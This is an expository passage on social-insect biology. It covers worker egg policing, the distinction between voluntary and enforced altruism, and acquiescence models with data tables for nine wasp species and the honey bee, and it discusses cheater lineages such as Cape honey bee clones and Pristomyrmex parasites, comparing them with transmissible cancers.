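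Bumblebees are a good test because Zanette and colleagues measured both hatching and policing in the same species. In an incubator, 58 per cent of workers' male eggs and 61 per cent of queens' male eggs hatched, which is not a significant difference. Yet in the colonies, nearly all the workers' eggs were eaten, while the queen's survived.

Hygiene may still explain some egg-eating in the carpenter ant, since many of its worker-laid eggs cannot develop normally. But it does not easily explain why workers became much more tolerant of worker-laid eggs after nine weeks with them, because that experience would not have made the eggs more viable.

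### What the police gain

None of these explanations requires workers to enforce the colony's interest at the expense of their own. A honey bee worker that eats a half-sister's egg makes room for a brother, who is more closely related to her. A bumblebee worker that eats an egg may be making room for her own. Where policing makes the colony more productive, the worker gains because the colony rears more of her relatives. The clonal ants are selfless in that their interests match the colony's, but their policing also spreads their own genes, because any increase in the colony's output produces more copies of those genes.

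Policing is poor evidence of how selfless a worker is, because it can protect a colony from selfish reproduction even when every worker would gain from reproducing selfishly. A honey bee worker's interest in destroying her nestmates' eggs is separate from her interest in laying her own, and she could do both.

Whether policing benefits workers also depends on whether the queen is alive. Once a honey bee colony has lost its queen and cannot replace her, eating a worker's egg no longer makes room for a brother. In most such colonies, workers give up eating each other's eggs and raise some of their sons in the time the colony has left. Châline describes a colony in which policing continued. Many workers activated their ovaries and laid eggs, but the colony died without rearing any males. The tendency to police had presumably evolved because it usually spread the workers' genes, but in this colony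 it could only hinder their spread.

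## Whether workers hold back by themselves or because they are policed

Policing explains why few eggs laid by workers survive, but not why most workers never lay any. When biologists dissected 10,634 honey bee workers from colonies with a queen, only about seven had active ovaries. Nestmates mostly destroy the egg and leave the worker that laid it alone, so she could lay another the next day.

Workers might hold back from laying eggs even without policing, because raising relatives can spread their genes better. Alternatively, policing may have made laying so unlikely to succeed that, over many generations, workers have almost lost the tendency to lay.

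### Voluntary and enforced altruism

In *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, Ratnieks and Wenseleers (2008) call these two possibilities voluntary and enforced altruism. Voluntary altruism is the level of altruism that natural selection favours in groups without coercion, meaning the punishment or policing of group members. Enforced altruism is the level it favours in groups with coercion.

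Voluntary and enforced altruism are both defined by which tendencies spread over generations, not by a worker's will or by what she would do if the coercion stopped. A worker can be an enforced altruist even if she has never laid an egg and no nestmate has ever attacked her.

A colony's altruism can also be partly voluntary and partly enforced. If selection would make 46 per cent of workers refrain from laying eggs without policing, and 99.9 per cent with it, then restraint is voluntary in 46 per cent of workers and enforced in another 53.9 per cent. Biologists call the enforced part acquiescence, meaning restraint that selection favours only because policing would make selfish reproduction fail.

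### The acquiescence model

Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, worked out how much policing it takes to make laying unprofitable. In their model, a worker who lays eggs does no other work. Let

- *n* be the number of workers in the colony,
- *q* be the number of male eggs the queen lays for each one that a laying worker lays, and
- *S* be the survival of worker-laid eggs relative to queen-laid eggs, so that policing that kills 98 per cent of them makes *S* 0.02.

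If no other worker lays, one who starts will replace a fraction *S*/*q* of the queen's sons with her own. The colony loses her labour, so it rears 1/*n* fewer males and new queens. The tendency to lay can spread only if

(*S*/*q*) × (*r* to a son − *r* to a brother) > (*r* to a brother + *r* to a sister) / *n*.

The model's figures for the European hornet are 400 workers, a *q* of 2.5 and a relatedness of 0.67 between sisters. The right-hand side is then (0.25 + 0.67)/400, or 0.0023. If policing kills half the workers' eggs, the left-hand side is (0.5/2.5) × 0.25, or 0.05. This is more than 20 times the right-hand side, so selection favours laying. If policing kills 98 per cent, the left-hand side falls to 0.002, just below the right-hand side, and selection no longer favours laying.

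When laying does pay, it spreads until so many workers lay that another would gain nothing by joining them. Solving the model for this balance gives the following shares of laying workers:

| Workers' eggs killed by policing | Hornet | Honey bee |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 54% |
| 50% | 19% | 54% |
| 90% | 15% | 53% |
| 95% | 11% | 52% |
| 98% | 0% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0% | 0% |

Weak policing barely reduces laying, because when many workers lay, each competes mainly with other workers, whose eggs are destroyed at the same rate as her own. Policing reduces laying noticeably only when so few workers' eggs survive that the queen's sons make up a substantial share of the males. In hornets, workers no longer benefit from laying when policing kills more than 97.7 per cent of their eggs. In honey bees the threshold is 99.8 per cent, because one bee's labour matters little in a colony of 35,000.

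The hornet fits the model fairly well. Policing kills about 98.0 per cent of workers' eggs, and 2.8 per cent of workers have active ovaries. In the honey bee, policing was measured as 98.4 per cent effective. The model predicts that about half the workers should lay at that level, but only 0.07 per cent do. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks attribute the honey bee's restraint to policing, but on their own figures policing is not effective enough to explain it under the model.

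Honey bee workers may lay less than the model predicts because each layer deprives the colony of more labour than the model assumes. *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* (Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues, 2004) varies this loss in a companion model. At the measured level of policing, selection would stop favouring laying only if each layer deprived her colony of the labour of about ten workers. In some species, layers do deprive the colony of more than their own labour. In queenless nests of the prairie yellowjacket, layers spent their active time laying or harassing other workers. Still, the labour of ten workers is a large loss. Attacks on workers with active ovaries, which neither model includes, may also reduce laying. The models therefore give a good reason to expect less laying where policing is very effective, but they do not explain why honey bee workers lay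 as little as they do.

### Nine wasps and the honey bee

If policing causes restraint, fewer workers should lay eggs in species that police more effectively. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, tested this in nine wasp species and the honey bee, the ten species with enough data.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks measured the effectiveness of policing in two ways. First, they compared how many worker-laid and queen-laid eggs survived in a comb, usually over about a day. In the tree wasp *Dolichovespula sylvestris*, 9.3 per cent of worker-laid eggs and 95.9 per cent of queen-laid eggs survived, a ratio of 0.097, so policing was 90.3 per cent effective. Second, they compared the share of male eggs laid by workers with the share of adult males that were workers' sons, since policing should make the second share smaller. For the tree wasp this gave 94.1 per cent.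 The two methods agreed well in three of the four species measured both ways, and differed by about ten points in the fourth, *Vespula rufa*. Wenseleers and Ratnieks used the average of the two estimates.

Biologists estimated how many workers laid eggs by dissecting them and counting those whose largest developing egg was at least half the size of a mature one. For colonies without a queen, the table also shows the share of workers that laid eggs and the share the companion model predicts.

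| Species | Relatedness among workers | Policing effectiveness | Layers with a queen | Layers without a queen | Predicted without a queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honey bee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36% | 70% |
| *Vespula germanica* | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 32% | 54% |
| *Vespula vulgaris* (common wasp) | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 30% | 49% |
| *Vespula rufa* | 0.58 | 72% | 9.2% | 20% | 42% |
| *Dolichovespula saxonica* | 0.62 | 87% | 11.9% | 12% | 38% |
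| *Dolichovespula sylvestris* (tree wasp) | 0.68 | 92% | 9.3% | 14% | 32% |
| *Vespa crabro* (hornet) | 0.68 | 98% | 2.8% | 12% | 32% |
| *Dolichovespula media* | 0.71 | 93% | 5.7% | 11% | 29% |
| *Dolichovespula norwegica* | 0.71 | 94% | 8.0% | 8% | 29% |
| *Polistes chinensis* (a paper wasp) | 0.75 | 41% | 32.0% | 26% | 25% |

In colonies with a queen, fewer workers laid eggs in species with more effective policing. The correlation was very strong (−0.94) and remained after Wenseleers and Ratnieks controlled for how the species are related. The pattern does not depend on the paper wasp, which is an extreme case. Fewer than 3 per cent of workers laid in the four species where policing was at least 98 per cent effective, compared with between 6 and 12 per cent in the other five.

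More workers laid eggs in species whose workers were more closely related (a correlation of +0.82). If restraint were voluntary, fewer would lay in those species, because closely related workers lose more when the colony's output falls. Policing probably explains the pattern. Workers gain most from policing when they are not closely related to each other's sons, so the species with the lowest relatedness tend to police most effectively, and policing seems to reduce laying by more than low relatedness increases it.

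Ten species is a small sample, and a correlation cannot establish that policing came first. The honey bee and the common wasp also have large colonies, so something else about large colonies could be responsible, although in the models large colony size by itself leads to more laying workers. Another possibility is that workers are worse at reproducing in species where they differ greatly from queens. Wenseleers and Ratnieks checked this by comparing the body lengths of queens and workers, and found no significant link with laying. The link was close to significant in colonies with a queen, but almost absent in those without one. Honey bee workers have much smaller ovaries than their queen, yet without her they are the most likely of the ten species to lay.

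### After the queen dies

A honey bee colony that loses its queen tries to rear a new one from her remaining young brood. If this fails, workers start to lay. According to *Genome Architecture Facilitates Phenotypic Plasticity in the Honeybee*, worker-laid eggs generally appear within two to four weeks, depending on the season. The 36 per cent in the table comes from dissections done 31 days after biologists removed the queens, when laying peaked. Châline, Ratnieks and Burke (2002) give 5 to 24 per cent for queenless colonies, but even 5 per cent is about 70 times the share in colonies with a queen.

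Workers do not stop policing as soon as they lose their queen. Miller and Ratnieks (2001), in *The timing of worker reproduction and breakdown of policing behaviour*, removed queens from hives and tested every week how quickly the workers ate eggs. Egg-eating generally increased at first, then fell or levelled off over four weeks. The change closely tracked the development of the workers' ovaries, so it is hard to tell whether workers prepared to lay because policing was weakening or for some other reason.

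Workers can activate their ovaries quickly when there is no queen. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Queen Loss Remodels Brain Dopamine and Hormonal Pathways During Worker Ovary Activation*, put newly emerged workers into queenless colonies where laying had already begun. Two weeks later, some workers' ovaries were fully active, some were partly active and some were inactive. Even in the inactive ovaries, several genes involved in hormone signalling were more active than in workers from colonies with a queen. Some workers that biologists count as holding back may therefore have begun to prepare for laying.

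Ants also respond to losing their queen. *Histone acetylation regulates the expression of genes involved in worker reproduction* reports that six weeks after experimenters removed the queens from *Temnothorax rugatulus* colonies, more workers had the small marks that an egg leaves in the ovary.

In the ten-species comparison, losing the queen reversed the effect of relatedness. More closely related workers were now less likely to lay (a correlation of −0.79). Hamilton's rule predicts this. When workers produce all the males, a worker who lays replaces a nephew with a son, while one who works helps to rear an additional nephew. Relatedness is 0.5 to a son and *r*/2 to a nephew, where *r* is the relatedness among workers. The two options are equally good when the ratio of layers to non-layers is

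(0.5 − *r*/2) : *r*/2,

which means that a share 1 − *r* of the workers should lay. This is 25 per cent if the queen mated with one male and 70 per cent if she mated with ten.

Queenless colonies therefore show voluntary restraint more clearly than colonies with a queen. While the queen lives, policing is usually strongest where relatedness gives workers the least reason to hold back, so it hides the effect of relatedness. After she dies and policing fades, the main influences left are relatedness and the harm that laying does to the colony. Most workers still do not lay, even in honey bees. At the model's balance point, though, a worker who refrains has the same inclusive fitness as one who lays.

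The model predicts the order of the species better than it predicts the share of workers that lay. In every species except the paper wasp, far fewer workers laid than it predicts. For queenless honey bee colonies it predicts 70 per cent, while the observed share was about 40 per cent, as rounded by Ratnieks and Wenseleers. They describe that share as close to a prediction of 54 per cent, but that prediction is for an unpoliced colony that still has its queen. Fewer workers may lay than predicted because each one that does reduces the colony's output by more than her own labour. Queenless colonies of three wasp species produced only 50 to 75 per cent as much as equally large colonies with a queen.

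### What else changes when the queen dies

Losing the queen changes how much harm a worker does by laying eggs, so comparing colonies before and after her death does not isolate the effect of policing. In a colony with a queen, a worker who lays instead of working reduces the number of new queens as well as males. A queenless colony can rear only males, so a laying worker does less harm there. Wenseleers and colleagues calculated the effect of this change alone. Without any policing, the share of workers that lay in a large colony with a queen should be (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the relatedness between workers, compared with 1 − *r* after she dies. Her death should therefore multiply the share by 1 + *r*, which is 1.3 in honey bees and 1.75 where all the workers are full sisters.

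In the four species where policing was at least 98 per cent effective, the observed share of layers rose about fourfold in the hornet, 20-fold in *Vespula germanica*, 29-fold in the common wasp and 500-fold in the honey bee. On the model's assumptions, the smaller fitness loss from laying cannot explain such increases. In the other six species, the share at most roughly doubled, and in three of them it stayed the same or fell. The change in fitness loss is enough to explain the results in four of these six species. In the other two, the share rose somewhat more than predicted from that change, increasing 2.2-fold instead of the predicted 1.6-fold in *Vespula rufa* and 2.0-fold instead of 1.7-fold in *Dolichovespula media*.

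This contrast is better evidence for enforcement than the correlation among colonies with a queen, because it compares each species with itself. But it clearly supports enforcement only where policing is nearly perfect. In *Dolichovespula norwegica*, policing kills 94 per cent of workers' eggs, yet 8 per cent of workers lay with or without a queen. The paper wasp data are also unreliable. In an earlier count, the share of workers laying eggs rose from 14 to 25 per cent after the queen's loss, but in the later figures it fell from 32 to 26 per cent.

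A colony's needs also change when it loses its queen. Its male eggs now have to come from workers, so some worker laying benefits everyone. But the colony needs very few layers. A honey bee worker can lay about ten eggs a day, so five workers could supply a colony that rears 50 males a day. When a third of the workers have active ovaries, several eggs often end up in a cell that can hold only one male. The workers lay far more eggs than the colony can use, as we would expect if each were competing for a share of the last males.

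*Melipona* workers cannot control which larvae become queens, so these bees can be compared with honey bees in colonies that still have a queen. Up to 20 per cent of *Melipona* females become queens, the share that theory predicts, according to Ratnieks and Wenseleers. The same theory predicts 56 per cent for honey bees if larvae could choose, but workers control the food, and only about 0.01 per cent become queens. This is strong evidence that coercion matters, but it is a different kind of coercion. An underfed honey bee larva never gets the chance to become a queen, so she has not evolved to turn it down.

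### Restraint in the individual worker

Over evolutionary time, enforcement can give workers a fixed tendency to hold back from laying eggs. Eating a worker's eggs does not harm her or stop her from laying again, so it works mainly by making genes for laying less successful. Ratnieks and Wenseleers contrast this with some ant species, in which workers attack a layer until her ovaries shrink. An ant may stop laying because she was attacked, but a honey bee worker usually holds back without ever having lost an egg.

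If the workers in a honey bee colony stopped eating each other's eggs while the queen was still alive, they might well continue to refrain from laying. Laying would then become more common only over generations, as workers more inclined to lay left more sons. A queenless colony cannot show whether this is right, because its workers have lost both the queen and the policing.

*Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony* (Châline, Martin and Ratnieks, 2004) describes an unusual colony that kept policing after losing its queen. All the workers' eggs failed, yet 12.6 per cent of workers had active ovaries. A second colony made from the same stock did the same eight weeks later. The workers' ovaries apparently became active because the queen, and perhaps the brood, was gone, not because their eggs were more likely to survive. Their earlier restraint was therefore probably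 not a response to policing they had experienced.

Moore and Liebig studied the reverse case, young carpenter ant colonies that have a queen but no policing. These colonies produced no males and their workers had undeveloped ovaries, which fits the suggestion that laying eggs does too much harm at this stage to be worthwhile. The ovary data are unpublished, and Moore and Liebig could not rule out some other form of coercion. If the suggestion is right, these workers hold back even though other ants would not eat their eggs, but only while the colony is small.

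The queen may also suppress her workers directly. Her pheromone helps keep honey bee workers' ovaries inactive, and if it does so against their interests, it is another kind of enforcement. Wenseleers and colleagues think workers more likely use the pheromone as a sign that the queen is alive and respond in their own interest. They point out that workers' egg-laying, both with and without a queen, broadly matches what would benefit them. The extreme restraint of honey bee workers at 98.4 per cent policing fits this explanation less well, so some direct suppression remains possible.

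On this evidence, most workers in strongly policed species are selfless in behaviour while the queen lives. Many are not selfless in disposition in any general sense, because they compete to lay once she is gone. Their restraint depends on having a queen, though possibly not on being policed. Workers that still refrain in queenless colonies come closer to a selfless disposition, though some may not have started laying yet. None of the ten species is selfless in interest, since relatedness among the workers never exceeds 0.75 and every worker is more closely related to her own sons than to any other male the colony could rear.

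## Cheater lineages that spread inside and between colonies

Biologists have found cheater lineages in honey bees and leafcutter ants, and even in two of the few ant species whose workers produce daughters without mating. A colony of these ants can consist almost entirely of genetic copies of one female, so its members should have no selfish interests, and there seems to be much less room for conflict than in honey bees and wasps.

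### How a mutation divides a clone

Clonal sisters have the same genes except where one of them has mutated. A single mutation barely changes their relatedness across the whole genome, but Hamilton's rule concerns relatedness at the particular gene that may spread. If a mutation makes an ant lay more eggs and do less work, that relatedness depends on how many of her nestmates carry the same mutation, and at first none do.

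While the mutation is rare in the population, a mutant's relatedness to her nestmates for this gene is roughly the share of the colony that carries it. This share starts near 0 and reaches 1 if her descendants replace everyone else. Suppose a colony has 100 ants, each of which would normally have five surviving offspring. A cheater has one more offspring than the workers around her, but because she does no work, the colony loses five offspring, with the loss spread evenly over all its members.

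| Cheaters among 100 ants | Offspring per cheater | Offspring per worker | Colony total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5 | 500 |
| 1 | 5.95 | 4.95 | 496 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 420 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 300 |
| 100 | 1 | – | 100 |

Cheaters always do better than the workers beside them, so their share of the colony keeps rising. But once there are more than 20 of them, they do worse than workers in a colony without cheaters. Hamilton's rule gives the same limit, because a cheater that gains one offspring while others lose five breaks even at a relatedness of 0.2. A cheater lineage that stays in one colony therefore loses its advantage as it grows, but one that keeps spreading to new colonies can stay rare and keep gaining.

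Gardner and Grafen's result for clonal groups still holds, because a colony containing a mutant is no longer clonal. High relatedness still limits how far a cheater can spread. When cells of the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* starve, they gather, and some die forming a stalk that lifts the others as spores. Relatedness in wild groups is so high that mutants that could destroy this cooperation should not spread, because they mostly end up with one another, and groups of them do badly.

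### Policing and mutant queens in the clonal raider ant

The clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*, has no queens, and all its workers can produce daughters from unfertilised eggs. In *Non-nest mate discrimination and clonal colony structure* (2013), Kronauer, Tsuji and colleagues measured an average relatedness of 0.99 within colonies on Okinawa. No colony contained more than one clonal line, and workers discriminated against ants from other colonies, especially those from other lines.

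These near-identical ants nevertheless police one another. Their colonies alternate between laying eggs and raising larvae, whose presence normally shuts down the adults' ovaries. Serafino Teseo and colleagues reported in 2013 that a few ants keep their ovaries active while there are larvae to raise, and that nestmates attack and kill these ants. As in the clonal ant *Platythyrea punctata*, policing is beneficial only because it protects the colony's output, since eggs laid at the wrong time disrupt the cycle the colony depends on. This policing works against any ant whose ovaries are active at the wrong time, whether from a mutation or an accident of development.

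It does not work against every kind of cheater. Trible, Chandra and colleagues (2023), in *A caste differentiation mutant elucidates the evolution of ant social parasites*, found winged females in a laboratory colony of an ant species in which none had ever been reported. They swapped eggs between winged and normal ants to test whether upbringing was responsible. Every swapped egg developed into the same type of ant as the one that laid it. The winged ants also resembled queens in having larger eyes and more ovarioles, the tubes that produce eggs.

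| | Normal ants | Queen-like mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs per ant per day | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Average raiding party, in unmixed colonies | 8.75 ants | 3.87 ants |
| Average raids started, in mixed colonies | 6.75 | 1.5 |
| Pupae that survive to become adults | 98.5%, whatever the mix | 100% if mutants are at most a tenth of the pupae, about 50% if they are more than half |

The mutants thus lay more than twice as many eggs as normal ants and do less of the raiding that feeds the colony, though they are about as good at rearing larvae. Mutant larvae survive less well when they compete with normal ones, and many mutants die while shedding the pupal skin, perhaps because of their bulky wings. When mutants are a minority, their gains and losses roughly cancel, so they make up about the same share of the young as of the adults. When they are common, far more of them die. Their poor survival and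 their need for normal ants, rather than policing, keep them from taking over. Trible and colleagues saw no aggression towards them.

The mutation seems very recent. Nine single-letter changes in DNA distinguish the mutants from the rest of their colony. An ant of this species should acquire about 1.6 such changes per generation, so nine would take about six generations. There were no intermediate forms, so a single genetic event probably produced the whole set of traits.

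That event may have exposed a variant that was already there. Normal ants have two different versions of a long stretch of chromosome 13, while the mutants have two copies of the same version. Clonal reproduction can cause this, because chromosomes occasionally exchange segments as the egg forms, and a daughter can then inherit the same version twice. Trible and colleagues suspect that one version produces queen-like ants without workers, but only when it is not paired with the other. They cannot rule out the 28 other mutations that distinguish the line as the cause. If they are right, every normal ant in this clone carries a version that can produce cheaters, and the ants' near-perfect relatedness has hidden it.

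### Cheaters that move to new colonies

Unlike the queen-like mutants, which lived in the colony where they arose, the cheaters of another queenless ant, *Pristomyrmex punctatus* of Japan, live in many colonies. Every female lays eggs without mating while she is young and takes over the colony's other work as she ages. Some colonies also contain larger females that have more ovarioles and do little except lay eggs.

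In *Cheater genotypes in the parthenogenetic ant Pristomyrmex punctatus*, Dobata, Sasaki and colleagues (2009) used genetic markers to test whether these large females were a kind of queen, with the same genes as the ants that fed them. They found 30 genotypes in one population, one of which consisted entirely of large females in every generation sampled between 2001 and 2008. Its mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to daughter, showed that it had arisen within the species. Some ordinary genotypes also seem to produce large females, presumably when food is plentiful, so the lineage probably began when its members started growing large regardless of conditions.

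Cheaters clearly harm their colony. In the field, nestmates reproduce less as the proportion of large females rises. In laboratory experiments that Dobata and Tsuji published in 2013, cheaters survived better and reproduced more than the workers they lived with, but groups of only cheaters failed to raise offspring. A cheater lineage confined to one colony would eventually die out with it.

This cheater lineage has lasted for an estimated 200 to 9,200 generations because cheaters migrate between colonies. The same genotype turns up in several colonies whose other members have different genotypes. But when Nakamura and Dobata (2025), in *Discrimination against non-nestmates functions to exclude socially parasitic conspecifics*, put cheaters into foreign colonies, only 6.7 per cent managed to join them. The host workers attacked the cheaters as they would any stranger, and the cheaters showed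 no special behaviour to avoid attack.

At that rate a lineage needs about 15 attempts for each new colony it enters. If every infested colony sent out more than 15 cheaters before it failed, the lineage would spread even though nearly all of them died. The number could be quite different in the field, where colonies vary in size and condition. Rockefeller University's *How ants distinguish friend from foe* describes experiments in which adult ants learned to tolerate foreigners through repeated exposure, so an intruder that survives its first days might become safer.

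Some parasitic species succeed somewhat more often per attempt. *Temnothorax kinomurai* produces only queens, which clone themselves and can live only by taking over colonies of a related ant. According to Live Science's *Every ant is a queen in this parasitic species*, only seven of 43 young queens (16 per cent) succeeded when researchers offered them host colonies. Those seven produced 57 offspring, all queens.

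A cheater lineage that moved too easily could also reach every colony and destroy the whole population, including itself. In *P. punctatus*, ants from nearby places are genetically more similar than ants from distant ones, which suggests that migrants rarely travel far. Colonies out of reach can then recover or replace those that cheaters have ruined. Cheaters and cooperators have lived in the same population for at least 25 years.

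### The Cape honey bee clone

In most honey bees, a worker cannot found a lineage of females, because her unfertilised eggs become males. Workers of the Cape honey bee, a subspecies from the far south of South Africa, can lay unfertilised eggs that become females. In these eggs, two of the nuclei produced by cell division fuse and restore the second set of chromosomes. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* reports that this happens in more than 99 per cent of Cape workers' eggs, compared with under 1 per cent in other honey bees.

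Producing daughters also removes the usual relatedness argument for policing. A Cape worker's daughter is almost a copy of her, so nestmates are as closely related to the daughter as to the worker herself. In a colony with 12 fathers, that relatedness averages about 0.29, the same as their average relatedness to the queen's daughters. A worker that replaced another worker's daughter with one of the queen's would therefore gain nothing unless the colony became more productive. The laying worker gains far more than an ordinary honey bee worker would, because her relatedness to her daughter is close to 1.

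The most destructive Cape workers enter colonies of the neighbouring subspecies *Apis mellifera scutellata* instead of living with their relatives. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* describes how the intruders develop active ovaries, produce queen-like pheromones, and lay eggs that develop into more of their own kind. The host queen disappears, the parasites gradually take over, and the colony dies.

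Parasitic Cape honeybee workers have spread on a large scale since 1990, after beekeepers moved Cape colonies north, and thousands of colonies die each year. The parasites in the host subspecies' range are all near-clonal descendants of one worker, and they now occupy about 275,000 square kilometres. Cape workers differ genetically in how readily they become the dominant egg-layer in a colony. When several lines compete in the same host colonies, selection favours the most dominant line, even if the colonies die quickly.

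Hosts have some defences. *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens* finds that queens can suppress parasitic workers by changing the secretions of the workers' mandibular glands, which produce a queen-like scent. *Colony introduction assays to study nestmate discrimination of the ant Pristomyrmex punctatus* compares the ant cheaters to Cape bees, which also have trouble getting past their hosts. The bees' low success rate evidently did not save the host population. A successful intruder leaves many daughters, and each can try another colony before the first colony dies. Beekeeping probably helped the parasites spread, because hives stand close together and travel long distances by road.

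### Honey bees whose eggs escape policing

Cheating can also spread through sons. In 1994 Benjamin Oldroyd and colleagues described an Australian honey bee colony whose queen was alive and laying, but whose workers had produced most of the males. Nearly all of those workers had the same father. Their half-sisters had the same queen and the same food but did not lay, so the difference was probably genetic. Biologists call such laying workers anarchistic.

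Breeding experiments confirmed that the tendency is heritable. Oldroyd and other biologists bred from anarchistic colonies and obtained a line in which workers regularly had sons despite the presence of a queen. In 2000, Oldroyd and Ratnieks found that workers in ordinary colonies removed anarchistic workers' eggs more slowly than those of normal workers, though faster than a queen's. The anarchistic workers had therefore partly overcome policing as well as the usual restraint on their ovaries.

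Anarchy may be so rare mainly because a worker needs both active ovaries and queen-like eggs. A worker who lays ordinary eggs gains little, because nestmates eat about 98 per cent of them. Oxley, Thompson and Oldroyd reported in 2008 that four regions of the genome influenced whether workers in crosses with the anarchistic line activated their ovaries, so ovary activation alone involves several genes.

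A clonal cheater must invade other colonies to spread, but it keeps its combination of genes intact. An anarchistic worker's genes reach new colonies more easily, because her sons fly out and mate with young queens, but mating breaks up the combination. Each son inherits only half his mother's genes, and the queen he mates with probably has none of the unusual variants, so some of that queen's daughters will lay eggs that policing workers soon remove.

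### Paternal lines that produce too many queens

Leafcutter ants of the genus *Acromyrmex* can cheat as larvae. Their queens mate with several males, so the larvae in a nest belong to different paternal lines. If only food and care determined which larvae became queens, each line should produce about the same share of the queens as of the workers. *Genetic royal cheats in leaf-cutting ant societies* (Hughes and Boomsma, 2008) found that a fifth of the lines produced more than their share of queens. In some lines this was probably part of a general tendency to grow large, while in others it seemed to involve the switch between queen and worker development.

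Another possible cause was *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside insect cells and can manipulate its hosts' reproduction. *Genotypes and phenotypes in a Wolbachia-ant symbiosis* found that the amount of *Wolbachia* differed somewhat between paternal lines of *Acromyrmex echinatior* but did not appear to affect which ants became queens.

Each biased line was rare, both in the population and within its colony. Hughes and Boomsma think this is how the lines avoid suppression, because workers would be more likely to notice and act against a line that produced many of the colony's queens. Hughes suggested in Live Science's *Cheating and Corruption Rampant Among … Ants* that males with these genes had "somehow" evolved to spread their offspring over more colonies, but the explanation needs a mechanism for this. Rarity alone is weak evidence for it, because a line would also be rare if it had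 arisen recently, or if colonies with many of its members had too few workers and left fewer descendants.

### A model in which selfish queens take over

A cheater that becomes common normally runs out of others to exploit. *Hybridization enables the fixation of selfish queen genotypes in eusocial colonies* (Weyna, Romiguier and Mullon, 2021) shows mathematically how a cheating genotype could escape this limit and spread until every member of the species carries it (fixation). This depends on queens mating with males of another species, as they sometimes do in many ants. The hybrid daughters rarely become fertile queens, so they form a dependable supply of workers.

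In the model, a larva's own genes determine how likely she is to become a worker, unless she is a hybrid, in which case she always does. Let *h* be the share of a queen's mates that belong to the other species, and *e* the efficiency of a hybrid worker compared with a normal one. If queens mate with very many males, selection leads to a state in which a non-hybrid larva becomes a worker with probability

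1/3 − 2*eh* / (3(1 − *h*)).

Without hybrids, a third of female larvae become workers. If hybrids work as well as normal workers (*e* = 1), the share of non-hybrid female larvae that become workers falls to a sixth when a fifth of mates are foreign, and to zero when a third are. Mutations that make larvae more likely to become queens can then keep spreading until all workers are hybrids. If hybrids work half as well, this happens once half of mates are foreign.

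Weyna and colleagues also let the queens' mating habits evolve. A queen does best with more workers than selection on her larvae produces, because a larva gains directly from becoming a queen herself. Selection therefore favours queens that produce more hybrid workers. More hybrids make each non-hybrid worker less necessary, which favours larvae that are even more selfish, and so on. If hybrids are at least half as efficient as normal workers, this process always ends with only hybrid workers and two thirds of mates foreign. If they are no more than a quarter as efficient, queens evolve to avoid foreign males. In between, the outcome depends on how much hybridisation there was at the start.

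The colonies do not collapse, because the queens replace the lost workers. When hybrids are half as efficient and two thirds of mates are foreign, the effective workforce is the same size as before the race began.

The number of mates matters because a queen now needs sperm from both species. With two thirds of males foreign, a queen that mates once has a one in three chance of getting only her own species' sperm, in which case she produces no workers and her colony fails. With ten mates, this risk is about 1 in 59,000. Worker loss is therefore impossible in the basic model if queens mate once. It becomes possible if queens can also produce some daughters without using sperm, since a queen with only foreign sperm can then still have daughters that become queens. But if too many daughters are clones of the queen, relatedness in the colony rises until a larva no longer gains from becoming a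 queen if this harms the others, and the cheater stops spreading.

In some ants, as the model predicts, queens come from matings within the lineage (or from no mating) and workers come from matings outside it. By 2021, biologists had described links of this kind between hybridisation and caste in 18 species or populations. There may be many more, because searches found new cases in five of 11 *Cataglyphis* species and three of nine *Messor* species.

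These ants do not prove that selfish larvae were the cause. An older hypothesis is that past hybridisation broke up combinations of genes needed for worker development, and that new hybridisation restores them. The model leaves out such gene interactions, which researchers have found to affect caste in one harvester ant. It also assumes that larvae fully control their caste, but in most species adults strongly influence it through food. There is little evidence that queens can choose between males of different species, though they would not need to if enough of the available males were from another species. The model best supports the claim that a selfish genotype can take over without destroying its colonies if others do the work it no longer does.

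### The comparison with cancer

Some biologists call cheater lineages social cancers. *Cancer*, an ecological review of tumours, uses the term for both the Cape bee clone and the *P. punctatus* cheaters. A tumour also begins when a mutation turns one member of a clone into the founder of a new line, which harms the whole as it multiplies. Relatedness doesn't protect against either, since the cells around a tumour are as closely related to it as normal clonal ants are to a mutant.

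Unlike almost all tumours, a cheater lineage can outlive its group. An animal's offspring start without its tumour because each grows from a single cell, but *P. punctatus* colonies can divide, so cheaters may be among the ants that form a new colony. Cheaters can also walk to another colony. They are more like the handful of cancers that pass between animals. One has spread among dogs through mating for thousands of years. Another spreads among Tasmanian devils when they bite each other, and threatens the species.

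These cancers have to get past a new host's immune system, much as a cheater has to get past the workers of a new colony. The dog tumour does this by changing the molecules that mark its cells as foreign. Tasmanian devils have such similar versions of these molecules that their immune systems often fail to recognise the devil tumour. The *P. punctatus* cheaters have no evident disguise of this kind, and hosts kill most of them. They are less specialised than either cancer in this respect, but they have persisted.

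The tumour comparison fits the other cases less well. The Cape clone did not arise from the colonies it kills, so it is closer to an infectious parasite. The leafcutter ants and anarchistic bees reproduce sexually, which mixes the cheaters' genes with those of the rest of the population in each generation. A cheater lineage also need not kill its host. The biased leafcutter lines live in working colonies, and in Weyna and colleagues' model the selfish genotype becomes the normal one.

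### Why cheater lineages are rare

Nobody knows how common cheater lineages are, because most would look much like their nestmates and only genetic tests would reveal them. Ant species that live off other ants' colonies give some indication of how often exploitation lasts. More than 400 of the roughly 14,000 known ant species do this, and the habit has evolved at least 91 times. Most of these parasites probably did not begin as cheaters in their own species' colonies. The species most likely to have begun that way are those that have lost their workers, a change that has evolved over a dozen times. Rockefeller University's *Illuminating the evolution of social parasite ants* describes these species as existing only as queens and surviving by keeping their numbers relatively low.

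Anarchistic bees could be scarce because they need several unusual traits at once, and the right mutations rarely occur together. Rare mutation is a weaker explanation for the scarcity of cheaters among clonal raider ants if one genetic event can produce an ant that lays twice as many eggs. But that event may depend on a hidden variant that many other clones lack.

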